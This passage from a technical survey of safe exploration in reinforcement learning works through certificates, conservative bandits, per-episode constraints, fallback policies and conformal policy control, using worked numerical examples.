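where R is the largest reward per step, T is the number of trajectories, γ is the discount factor, and KL measures how far the distribution has moved from an earlier reference distribution. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, τ = 100, KL = 10 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 670 trajectories to bring the margin down to 10, a tenth of the maximum return.

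PB-SAC was competitive with the standard algorithm it builds on in four simulated robot-movement tasks, and its certificates became tighter during training. In HalfCheetah, a task with a running two-legged robot, the certificates became informative within 100,000 steps.

These certificates guarantee less than an IPOC bound. They don't limit the optimality gap, and the theorem covers one batch of data at a time instead of all certificates in a run. The agent has to estimate τ, and the bound can be overconfident if the estimate is too low. The average policy has to run before the algorithm can compute the certificate, and the policy then keeps changing until the next update.

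Other recent methods are applied only after training. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) obtains tight bounds by running the trained policy for a few evaluation episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 test runs for each policy and set of conditions, which gives a margin of about 1.2% of the possible range at 95% confidence. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) helps an operator decide whether to deploy a trained policy, use a fallback controller or reject the policy. These methods suit an operator who can test policies in a simulator, but they don't protect the first person to encounter a new policy outside the simulator.

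*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) issues a certificate before the policy runs, but it only limits the amount of unsafe data in the training set and guarantees nothing definite about the policy itself. Some random seeds still produced bad policies. Three statistics about the selected data, all available before the policies ran, each explained only about a tenth of the variation in the policies' costs. The paper concludes that the operator can identify a bad seed only by running its policy.

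### Refusing a policy

A certificate lets the operator refuse to run a bad policy or choose another one, though it doesn't prevent the algorithm from producing bad policies. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is small enough, and otherwise collecting more data. However, running the refused policy may be the way to get the missing data.

Suppose the clinic refuses every policy with a certificate above 0.5 and gives the patient the standard drug instead. In the example above, it refuses the new drug, whose certificate is 1.14. The next patient provides data only on the standard drug, so the new drug's upper limit stays at 0.548. The algorithm keeps proposing the new drug with the same certificate, and the clinic keeps refusing it. If the new drug works with probability 0.54 and the first 30 uses were unlucky, the clinic will never find out. The IPOC bound doesn't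 rule this out, because it limits the number of large certificates only if the agent runs the policies it proposes.

Lenders have a similar problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as further examples.

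Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, explains that if each person chooses what looks best, a whole population can fail to explore, just as a greedy agent can. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the same problem in MDPs, where users choose their own policies and the algorithm can only make recommendations.

Slivkins considers a platform that knows more than any single user and mixes some exploration into its recommendations. This works only if the platform withholds some of what it knows, and certificates make that harder. For example, a patient who sees an interval of [0.15, 1.29] for the new drug and [1.12, 1.28] for the standard one has a good reason to decline the new drug.

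Some interventions let the agent keep learning. If the company charges less when a certificate is large, the policy still runs and provides data. A substitute policy also provides useful data if it visits some of the same states and takes the same actions there. The clinic could accept one in twenty of the policies it would normally refuse. If the new drug's observed success rate stays at 0.3, the two further uses needed to change the algorithm's choice would then take 26 proposals on average. Alternatively, the algorithm itself can decide when to use a baseline policy, based on the reward it has earned so far.

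## Keeping total reward close to a known baseline

Many operators already have a policy that works well enough, such as prescribing the standard drug or showing the current version of a website. They can let an agent explore on the condition that its total reward never falls far below what this baseline policy would have earned.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce this idea with a fictional company that wants to test new designs for its website. The company needs cash for its daily operations, so it can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. They turn this into the condition

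V_1 + V_2 + … + V_k ≥ (1 − α) · k · V_b for every k,

where V_j is the expected reward of the option used in episode j, V_b is the expected reward of the baseline, and α is the fraction that the operator is willing to lose. The condition concerns expected rewards, so a run of bad luck doesn't violate it. The agent has to estimate the values of new options, so it can only meet the condition with probability at least 1 − δ.

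### The exploration budget

The agent's budget is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side. Each episode on the baseline adds αV_b to it, and each episode on an option with value V changes it by V − (1 − α)V_b.

Suppose the road, worth 0.6 per episode, is the baseline and α is 0.1, so the agent's expected total must be at least 0.54 per episode. Each episode on the road yields 0.06 more than this minimum. The agent knows nothing yet about the corridor, which could be worth 0, so trying it once could yield 0.54 less than the minimum. The agent must therefore take the road nine times before it can try the corridor once. After these ten episodes, its expected total is at least 5.4, which is 90% of the 6.0 that the road alone would have yielded. If α were 0, the road would yield no surplus and the agent could never start exploring.

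Showing a new design to a fixed 10% of visitors, as many companies do, would also satisfy the condition. But an agent can increase the share of new options as it learns that they are good. In Conservative UCB, the main algorithm of the 2016 paper, the agent does the following before each episode:

1. It finds the option with the highest upper estimate, as in UCB.
2. It computes what the budget would be after trying this option if every new option tried so far, including this one, were only worth its lower estimate.
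3. It tries the option if this budget is not negative, and otherwise runs the baseline.

The table shows how this works in world A, where the corridor is worth 0.9, if the observed success rate stays at 0.9. The margin after n tries is √(ln(20)/(2n)), the same as for the earlier optimistic agent.

| Corridor tries so far | Lower estimate | Total road episodes needed before the next try |
|---|---|---|
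| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 5 |

The agent tries the corridor in episodes 10, 20 and 29. By episode 29 it has taken the road 26 times, which is enough to allow all later tries, so it stays in the corridor from then on. Because of the condition, it earns 26 × 0.3 = 7.8 less reward than an agent that takes the corridor from the start. With α = 0.01, it would need 280 episodes on the road and would earn 84 less.

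In world B, if the observed rate is 0.1 throughout, the agent makes the same six tries as the unconstrained optimistic agent but spreads them over 60 episodes. The road is the best policy there, so waiting does not reduce the agent's reward.

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, runs the baseline until the budget covers the largest total loss UCB could incur over all n episodes, then runs UCB without further checks. Wu and colleagues show that this can multiply the regret bound by about 1/(αV_b), whereas Conservative UCB adds a term of order K/(αV_b) for K new options, up to logarithmic factors. For one new option, 10,000 episodes and αV_b = 0.06, the bound is about 1,670 for BudgetFirst and 117 for Conservative UCB, ignoring constants and logarithms.

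*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to options described by features, such as personalised adverts. The agent tries the optimistic option only if the condition would hold for every set of weights still consistent with the data. The paper proves that the extra regret from being conservative stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs.

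Both papers first assume that the operator knows the baseline's value. Kazerouni and colleagues consider this reasonable because a company usually has plenty of data on its current strategy.

### Four possible conditions for an MDP

If episodes reset, the condition applies directly to MDPs, with V_j as the value of the policy in episode j. Without resets, an experiment can leave the agent in a worse state than the baseline would have reached, so returning to the baseline may not add to the budget at first.

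Suppose the clinic treats one patient indefinitely, with the standard drug as the baseline and α = 0.1. The standard drug earns 0.83 per visit on average, so it normally adds 0.083 to the budget at each visit. If an experiment leaves the patient unstable when they would otherwise have been stable, their expected total reward falls by 5/3. The clinic then needs 20 visits on the standard drug to make up for it.

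Garcelon and colleagues consider four ways to state the condition in this setting, of which only the last works.

The agent's total reward can be overstated if it is computed by adding up, at each step, the gain of the policy that the agent is running, and then compared with the baseline's gain. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 per step forever has a gain of 1. If the agent drops it after 500 steps, the gains add up to 500, although the agent earned nothing.

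One could instead compare the rewards the agent actually receives with those the baseline would have received. No algorithm can guarantee that its rewards stay close to the baseline's, because even the best policy can earn little by chance. In the three-visit clinic, a patient on the standard drug earns no reward with probability 0.25. If two patients both take this drug, there is a 19% chance that the first earns nothing and the second earns something, which puts the first patient's total below 90% of the second's despite identical treatment. Allowing for such randomness would require a margin of order √t after t steps, so the condition would loosen over time.

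Some bandit problems allow a condition on the rewards actually received, as in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), this work assumes a default option with a fixed, known reward. If the road always gave a reward of exactly 0.6, nine episodes on it would earn enough to meet the condition after one try of the corridor, whatever happened there.

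Taking the expected total reward of the whole learning process removes the effect of luck and accounts for the states that the agent's experiments lead to. However, the agent can't check whether this expected total is close to the baseline, because the expectation covers all the runs that the algorithm might have had, and the agent sees only one. It could simulate its own learning many times in an estimated MDP, but this would take far too much computation, and the error would grow with the length of the run.

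Garcelon and colleagues therefore fix the sequence of policies that the agent has actually chosen and consider running it again from the same starting state. The policies stay the same in this rerun, even though different data would have led to different choices. The expected reward of the rerun must be at least (1 − α) times that of the baseline over the same number of steps. The agent can check this condition from its own data, because it only has to estimate how good each chosen policy is. With resets, the expected reward of the sequence is the sum of the policies' values.

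### CUCRL2 step by step

CUCRL2 is a conservative version of UCRL2 for the continuing setting. To check the budget, the agent needs each policy's gain and its bias, which measures how much the starting state adds to or subtracts from the total reward. Let h be the difference between the highest and lowest bias across starting states. Over t steps, the expected total reward lies within h of t times the gain. For the standard drug, h is 5/3, so the expected total reward over 100 visits is between about 81.7 and 85.

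Before each period, the agent:

1. computes an optimistic policy, exactly as in UCRL2;
2. evaluates this policy in the least favourable MDP in the confidence set, which gives a lower limit on its gain and an estimate of h;
3. adds up low estimates of the reward from all earlier periods, counting each period as its length times the policy's lowest gain, minus h;
4. adds the reward that the proposed policy would earn at its lowest gain in the coming period;
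5. runs the proposed policy if the total is high enough to meet the condition, and otherwise runs the baseline for the whole period.

The doubling rule makes it hard to predict how long a period will last, so CUCRL2 also limits each period to at most one step longer than the one before. The check uses this maximum length whenever the proposed policy might reduce the budget.

For example, suppose the clinic's next period could last 50 visits, and the lowest plausible gain of the proposed policy is 0.35. The condition requires 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75 per visit, so the period could take 50 × (0.75 − 0.35) = 20 from the budget, leaving aside the allowances for h. If the budget is empty, the clinic has to use the standard drug for 240 visits before it can run the proposed policy.

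Data from the baseline also narrow the confidence set, so the agent may learn something useful while it saves.

The episodic version, conservative UCB-VI, chooses an optimistic policy as UCB-VI does, then computes a lower estimate of that policy's value, much as ORLC does for its certificates. The agent runs the policy if the sum of the lower estimates for all exploratory episodes and the known value of all baseline episodes satisfies the condition.

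This avoids the deadlock of a clinic that refuses every policy with a large certificate. In that example, the new drug's value was between 0.15 and 1.29. If the standard drug has a value of 1.2 and α is 0.1, each patient on the standard drug adds 0.12 to the budget, while the new drug could use up as much as 1.08 − 0.15 = 0.93. The clinic can therefore try the new drug after eight patients on the standard one.

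### Guarantees

With high probability, CUCRL2 meets the condition at every step and its regret is of order √T, the same dependence on T as UCRL2's. The extra regret is mainly the number of steps spent following the baseline times the difference between the best gain and the baseline's gain.

The theorem assumes an ergodic MDP, which rules out traps, and a baseline whose gain and bias the operator knows. If the operator doesn't know them, the agent can use a high estimate to compute what the baseline would have earned and a low estimate to compute what the baseline earned when it was actually used. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic.

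The number of steps on the baseline can also grow as √T, whereas in comparable bandit problems it stays bounded or grows only logarithmically with time. One reason is that the agent has to subtract an allowance for an unfavourable starting state in every period, and the number of periods grows as √T. In the episodic setting, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

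The constants are large. The agent has to find a lower limit on the reward of any policy it runs, including policies that move around the environment slowly, so the constants contain the worst-case diameter, which is usually much larger than the ordinary one. It is an open question whether this dependence is necessary. Even in the clinic with two states and two drugs, with the new drug as the baseline, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on baseline steps falls below the total number of steps only after about 6 billion visits. Until then, the agent could run the baseline at every step without violating the theorem.

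### The inventory experiment

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop that can store up to six items. At the start of each month, a manager decides how many items to order to meet uncertain demand. Ordering and storing items costs money, and selling them earns it. The baseline restocks to four items whenever the stock is lower. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the baseline's gain is 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times for 70,000 steps.

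At first, CUCRL2 could only run the baseline. It then began to alternate between the baseline and exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. This happened sooner when the permitted loss α was larger. Over the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 met the condition for every value of α tested. Unconstrained UCRL2 violated it many times, especially for small α, but learned faster.

A larger simulation modelled a machine with several components that wear out, using 121 states and four actions. The baseline had a gain of 0.82, the best policy had a gain of 0.89, and α was 0.001. CUCRL2 never violated the condition, while UCRL2 violated it 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures.

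In an episodic experiment with α = 0.05 on a small grid with a pit, UCB-VI failed to meet the condition in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

Unlike the version of CUCRL2 in the theorem, the one used in the inventory experiment re-evaluated all its earlier policies with the latest data after each period. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the proof of the regret bound no longer applies. Re-evaluation can make a considerable difference, as in world A of the road-and-corridor example, where an agent that never revises its estimates of earlier tries needs 47 episodes on the road instead of 26.

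### The minimum price of caution

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much budget an agent needs in the episodic setting. Let Δ_b be the optimality gap of the baseline. If the agent's m exploratory episodes have a total regret of R(m), they use up

R(m) − m(αV_b + Δ_b)

of the budget. The second term appears because an episode can be worse than the best policy by up to αV_b + Δ_b and still not reduce the budget.

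For a good learning algorithm, R(m) grows as ξ√m, where ξ depends on how hard the problem is. The amount used therefore rises to a maximum of ξ²/(4(αV_b + Δ_b)), then falls as the agent learns policies better than the baseline. The agent never needs more than this maximum, however long it runs, so the number of baseline episodes is the maximum divided by αV_b, the amount each baseline episode adds.

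For example, suppose ξ = 3, with αV_b = 0.06 and Δ_b = 0.3 as in world A. Exploration then uses at most 6.25, which requires about 104 baseline episodes, and these add 31 to the regret. After about 70 exploratory episodes, the agent has recovered everything it used.

BudgetFirst saves far too much because Wu and colleagues designed it to save enough to cover the loss of the entire run. Yang and colleagues show that saving first and then exploring is nearly optimal if the operator knows V_b and Δ_b and saves only the maximum above.

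The same calculation turns a lower bound on ordinary regret into one for conservative agents. In MDPs, the regret over K episodes must be at least of order

√(SAH³K) + SAH³Δ_b / (αV_b(αV_b + Δ_b)),

and Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of caution. In the earlier result for conservative UCB-VI, it was larger by a factor of SH², which is 40,000 for 100 states and 20 steps.

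Even the improved bound can be large. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, a baseline value of 10 and a gap of 2, the agent has to run the baseline for about 2.7 million episodes if α is 0.1, and for about 38 million if α is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the baseline is nearly optimal, running it loses little reward. A poor baseline loses more per episode, but exploratory policies soon earn more than it does.

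### Checking the budget without a model

CUCRL2 and conservative UCB-VI estimate every transition probability, which is impractical when there are very many states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids these estimates by using importance sampling, which estimates the value of a new policy from episodes that the agent ran with other policies.

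Each old episode is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose each of an episode's three actions with probability 0.5, and the new one would choose each with probability 0.6. The episode then counts (0.6/0.5)³ = 1.73 times. The transition probabilities cancel out, so the agent doesn't need to know them.

The algorithm, COPTIMIST, selects the policy with the highest upper estimate and uses lower estimates to check the budget. Being conservative adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. With 100 actions instead of three, the weight in the example would be about 83 million, and a single episode could determine the estimate. COPTIMIST therefore caps the weights and allows for the resulting bias.

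The guarantee holds only if all policies overlap enough for data from some to be informative about the others. A policy that always takes the road and one that always takes the corridor don't overlap enough. The method can certify a new policy only when that policy resembles a mixture of old ones. Finding the policy with the highest upper estimate can also be difficult when there are infinitely many candidates.

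### Conservative bandits in 2026

Several papers from 2026 change what the agent knows about the baseline, or how it can fall back on it.

Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, studies the case where the operator is unsure how good the baseline is. The usual check compares a low estimate of the new option with a high estimate of the baseline, which counts any shared uncertainty twice. Suppose a new option is identical to the baseline, both are worth between 0.5 and 0.7, and α is 0.05. The check gives 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.7 = −0.165, so the option appears to use up budget, but it actually adds at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Cheng's algorithm instead estimates the difference between the new option and the baseline directly. An extended version also re-evaluates all earlier choices as data accumulate, and Cheng proves that it still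 meets the condition with high probability.

In simulations with 32 new options per round, agents started with 20 observations of varied options. The usual check made the agent fall back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. Estimating the difference directly reduced this to 19.4%, and re-evaluating earlier choices reduced it to 0.5%. When all 20 initial observations came from the baseline, the three figures were 94.1%, 91.8% and 12.1%. In this second case, an unconstrained algorithm violated the condition in 16.4% of runs. None of the conservative agents ever violated it. The simulated rewards fitted the algorithm's linear model exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

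In some applications, such as some fine-tuning of language models, the agent never sees a reward and learns only which of two options a user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that Kazerouni and colleagues' check can fail in this setting, so that regret grows in proportion to time. Comparisons reveal only differences between options, so a low estimate of an option's absolute value may never improve.

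Deb and colleagues instead score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, and apply the condition to the better option of each pair. When the agent falls back on the baseline, their algorithm pairs it with whichever promising option gives the most information, because comparing the baseline with itself teaches the agent nothing. The extra regret from caution doesn't grow with time, but it can be large. If one option can beat another 99.3% of the time, the bound contains a factor of about 22,600. The condition also allows the agent to show a user one terrible answer as long as the other is good.

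*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* replaces the permitted fraction with an allowance that grows only logarithmically with time, which is much stricter in the long run. With a baseline worth 0.6 per episode and α = 0.1, the usual condition permits a total loss of 60,000 over a million episodes, while the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The algorithm benefits from a randomized baseline that sometimes picks each option, because running the baseline then also provides data on the alternatives.

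In *SHPRR* (2026), the agent can't run the baseline. It has a fixed number of tries to find the best option, and its total reward may never fall more than an amount B below what the baseline would have earned on average. If B is 3 and the baseline earns 0.6 per try on average, five failures in a row use up the allowance. The agent can regain allowance only from tries that earn more than 0.6.

### What a large budget permits

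A condition on total reward protects the operator's total, but it can permit a very bad policy in any single episode. After 9,000 episodes on the road with α = 0.1, the agent has a budget of 540. It could run a policy worth nothing for the next 1,000 episodes and still meet the condition.

Learning a better policy makes this problem worse. In world A, each episode in the corridor adds 0.36 to the budget, six times as much as an episode on the road. After a million episodes in the corridor, the condition would permit more than 660,000 consecutive episodes without any reward. The budget will eventually be so large that CUCRL2 accepts every policy UCRL2 computes. CUCRL2 can then return to bad policies late in learning, just as UCRL2 does.

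This may be acceptable for the company in the original example, since cash earned last year can pay for an experiment today, but one patient's gain can't offset another patient's loss. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore compare each episode with the baseline separately.

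## Meeting a constraint in every episode

A patient may want treatment that is nearly as good as the standard drug, whatever earlier patients received. The operator can then set a minimum V_min and require

value of π_k ≥ V_min for every episode k,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run. Under this condition, the agent can't save up a budget in some episodes and spend it in others.

Suppose the road is worth 0.6 and the minimum is 0.54. The corridor could be worth 0, so the agent can't take it with certainty, even after a million episodes on the road. But it can choose at random, taking the corridor with probability ρ and the road otherwise. Its expected reward is then at least 0.6(1 − ρ), which meets the minimum if ρ is at most 0.1.

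The permitted probability rises as the agent learns. If its lower estimate for the corridor is L, it may take the corridor with probability 0.06 / (0.6 − L). In world A, with an observed success rate of 0.9, this probability is 0.19 after four tries and about 0.7 after ten. After twelve tries, the agent can take the corridor every time. By then it has taken the road in about 46 episodes on average, compared with 26 under the budget method, which can re-evaluate its earlier tries and use the surplus.

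This rule constrains only the expected reward before the draw. In world B, the mixture has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, which meets the minimum, but one person in ten enters the corridor, where the expected reward is only 0.1. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition that applies to the option the agent chooses in each round, so a random choice between the road and the corridor would not meet it.

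### StepMix

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), extends the idea to MDPs with an algorithm called StepMix. The operator supplies the baseline policy and V_min, but doesn't need to know the baseline's exact value. Before each episode, the agent:

1. computes an optimistic policy, using bonuses based on variance;
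2. builds H + 1 candidates, each of which follows the baseline for some number of steps and the optimistic policy for the rest of the episode;
3. computes a lower estimate of each candidate's value;
4. finds the candidate with the earliest switch whose lower estimate is at least V_min;
5. mixes it with the candidate that switches one step earlier, so that the mixture's lower estimate is exactly V_min.

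If the optimistic policy passes on its own, the agent runs it unmixed. If no candidate passes, the agent runs the baseline.

Averaging action probabilities can make a policy worse, but here the two candidate policies differ at only one step, so the mixture's value is exactly the weighted average of their values.

For example, suppose the clinic requires a value of 1.08 and knows that its standard drug is worth 1.2. As in the certificate example, the new drug's success probability could be as low as 0.052 and its value as low as 0.15. Giving the standard drug first and the new one from the second visit is worth at least 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.052 = 0.976. StepMix therefore gives the standard drug at the first visit and switches to the new one at the second with probability (1.2 − 1.08) / (1.2 − 0.976) = 0.54.

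If the new drug's true success probability is 0.3, this gives about 27 uses of the new drug on unstable patients per 100 patients. A lottery that picks one drug for the whole episode could assign the new drug to only 11% of patients, which gives about 19 uses. Switching late risks less reward, so the clinic can do it more often.

With κ as the baseline's value minus V_min and Δ_b as the baseline's optimality gap, the regret of StepMix is at most of order

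√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ_b(1/κ² + S/κ),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the best possible rate without any constraint, so caution adds only a fixed amount of regret, however long the agent runs. In two earlier algorithms, OptPess-LP and DOPE, a factor of 1/κ multiplies the term that grows with K.

The fixed amount can still be very large. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, κ = 1 and Δ_b = 2, it is about 2.4 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal, but the corresponding amount in Yang and colleagues' lower bound, which is for the weaker condition on total reward, is only about 5 million in this example.

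The paper tests StepMix on random MDPs with five states, five actions and three steps. StepMix never fell below the minimum, while an unconstrained algorithm did in early episodes. A stricter minimum delayed learning, and a better baseline helped it. In a second test, DOPE left the baseline earlier than StepMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

The paper also presents EpsMix, which randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode. It learned slightly faster than the other algorithm. Li and colleagues motivate their condition with the example of a robot that must avoid damage while it learns to walk. But both algorithms constrain only the expected reward, so neither rules out damage in a particular episode.

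### Separate limits on cost

The constrained MDPs mentioned earlier often limit the expected total cost of an episode. The cost could be energy use, collisions or side effects. A minimum on reward is a special case, in which the cost of each step is 1 minus its reward and the limit is H − V_min.

Many algorithms for constrained MDPs limit only the total violation over all episodes. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a soft total, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it, from a hard total, which counts only the excesses. Suppose the agent alternates between policies that exceed the limit by 0.1 and policies that stay 0.1 below it. After a million episodes, the soft total is zero but the hard total is 50,000. Even a small hard total allows an occasional severe violation, just as low regret allows an occasional very bad policy.

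Methods that put an adjustable penalty weight on cost tend to oscillate, and *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measures this in simulations of a quadrotor and a building. The weight starts at zero, so the agent exceeds the limit at first, and later the weight swings up and down. The older methods exceeded the limit about four times as often as the paper's own method on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building. Even the new method guarantees only that the total violation grows slowly.

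Other guarantees cover only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers a relaxed version, which allows this policy to exceed the limit slightly, and a strict version, which allows no violation.

### Searching for a baseline with more slack

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require the expected cost to stay within the limit in every episode. "Adversarial" means that the losses the agent tries to minimise can change arbitrarily between episodes. The transition probabilities and average costs stay the same.

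The agent starts with a baseline policy and an upper bound on its cost. An earlier algorithm, S-OPS, computes an upper estimate of a new policy's cost and runs the baseline instead with probability

λ = (new policy's cost − limit) / (new policy's cost − baseline's cost).

With a cost limit of 10, a baseline whose cost is at most 9, and a new policy whose cost could be 20, λ is 10/11, so the agent runs the new policy in one episode in 11. If the baseline's cost is 9.9, the agent runs the new policy in only one episode in 101. Exploration is therefore very slow when the baseline's cost is close to the limit.

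Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with more slack and then uses it as the new baseline. During the search, it mixes each new policy with the original baseline to keep the expected cost within the limit. The search ends once it has found a policy with at least half of the largest possible slack.

Let d be the slack of the original baseline and ρ the largest slack of any policy. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the MDP, the regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) for MA-OPS and √T/d for S-OPS. For d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, these expressions equal 11,000 and 100,000.

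Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can have a better dependence on T, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. To show that the 1/(dρ) term is unavoidable, they use two environments that differ in which of two actions is safe. A policy that is safe in both can take these actions with probability at most of order d/ρ, and each attempt gives information of order ρ². The agent therefore gains information of order dρ per episode and needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the environments apart.

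### Falling back on a cautious policy

An agent can also decide during the episode whether it is still safe to explore. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER, which starts with a cautious "prior policy" from a simulator or from logged data. At each step, the agent adds up:

- the cost so far in this episode;
- a high estimate of the remaining cost if it takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy.

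If the cost so far plus the high estimate is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 10. If the cost so far is 4 and the high estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the cost so far is 7 and the high estimate is 4, the total is 11 and it follows the prior policy.

This protects an individual better than a lottery at the start does, because each exploratory action must fit within the limit given what has already happened in that episode. The guarantee still covers only the expected cost, so bad luck after an accepted action can push the actual cost above the limit.

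The agent trains its exploratory policy in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends where the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior policy when it can safely earn more without it. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages it to collect data that will let it do more in later episodes.

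Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER respects the limit in every episode and its regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. The proof assumes that:

- the prior policy is safe in every environment that the agent initially considers possible;
- the environment's dynamics are smooth, with known bounds on how complicated they can be;
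- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the agent's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and nothing guarantees that these estimates are reliable.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. The reported cost was normally an average over 128 trajectories, so single trajectories may have exceeded the limit. SOOPER also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit throughout and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward.

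In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent draws many possible models of the environment and runs only policies that are safe in all of them, with some margin. It does not use a separate fallback. The proof requires enough samples for at least one model to be close to the true one. The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions and with the square of B, a bound on the initial model's error. For four dimensions and δ = 0.05, it is at least 9,000 if B is 2 and at least 197 million if B is 3.

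Far fewer samples were enough in the experiments. When the agent checked safety only in its average model, it violated the constraint in both simulated tasks.

Their guarantee of near-optimal reward also covers only policies that the agent can reach through gradual, safe changes to its initial policies. The agent may never find the best policy if reaching it requires trying unsafe ones first.

### Expanding a set of safe states

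A limit on expected cost is too weak for some applications because a single unsafe state can destroy the equipment. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) require every state the agent enters to have a safety value above a threshold. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, starts from a few states known to be safe and uses nearby measurements to certify others.

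The method relies on a known limit, L, on how fast safety can change with distance. Suppose L is 0.08 per grid cell, the safety threshold is 0, and measurements show that a cell has a safety value of at least 0.25. A cell three steps away then has a value of at least 0.25 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.01, so it is safe.

The agent must also be able to reach the new cell and return from it through certified cells, so a flat crater floor with no way out stays off limits. It then considers the certified cells that border possibly safe ones, goes to the one whose safety value is most uncertain, takes a measurement and repeats the process. Once the uncertainty is small enough everywhere in the certified set, it turns to earning reward there.

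With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, but it must know in advance where each action leads. Only the rewards and safety values are unknown, so this is a much easier problem than learning a fully unknown MDP.

Murali and colleagues tested the method on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees made about a sixth of the cells unsafe. Their algorithm entered no unsafe cells, while an older method based on Gaussian processes entered one. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for the older method. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states, compared with 674 for the older method, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure can't be a count of distinct cells.

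### Limiting departure from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe reference policy and an untested new policy that may perform better. The operator chooses a tolerance α for the average loss, which could be the share of actions that violate a constraint. In each round, the agent sees one context, such as a user's question, and takes one action.

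The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the reference policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy takes a familiar action 90% of the time and a riskier one 10% of the time, while the new policy takes them 20% and 80%. With β = 2, the cap reduces the riskier action's probability from 80% to 20%, and after rescaling, each action has a probability of 50%. If the familiar action violates the constraint in 5% of cases and the riskier one in 30%, the violation rate is 7.5% for the reference policy, 25% for the new policy and 17.5% for the capped policy.

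To choose β, the agent uses importance sampling on past outcomes to estimate how often each capped policy would violate the constraint. It then adds an allowance for the next outcome being the worst possible. It starts with a small β, tries larger values until the estimated risk exceeds α, and uses the last value before that happened. If it instead picked the largest β with an acceptable estimate, it would tend to favour policies whose risk looked low by chance.

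The expected loss is then at most α + max(α, B − α) · ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change if one observation were different. For α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The exact weights in the theorem take too long to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

In a test on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. The method limited this share, and tolerances somewhat above 0.6 led to slightly better designs, probably because the agent wasted fewer tries.

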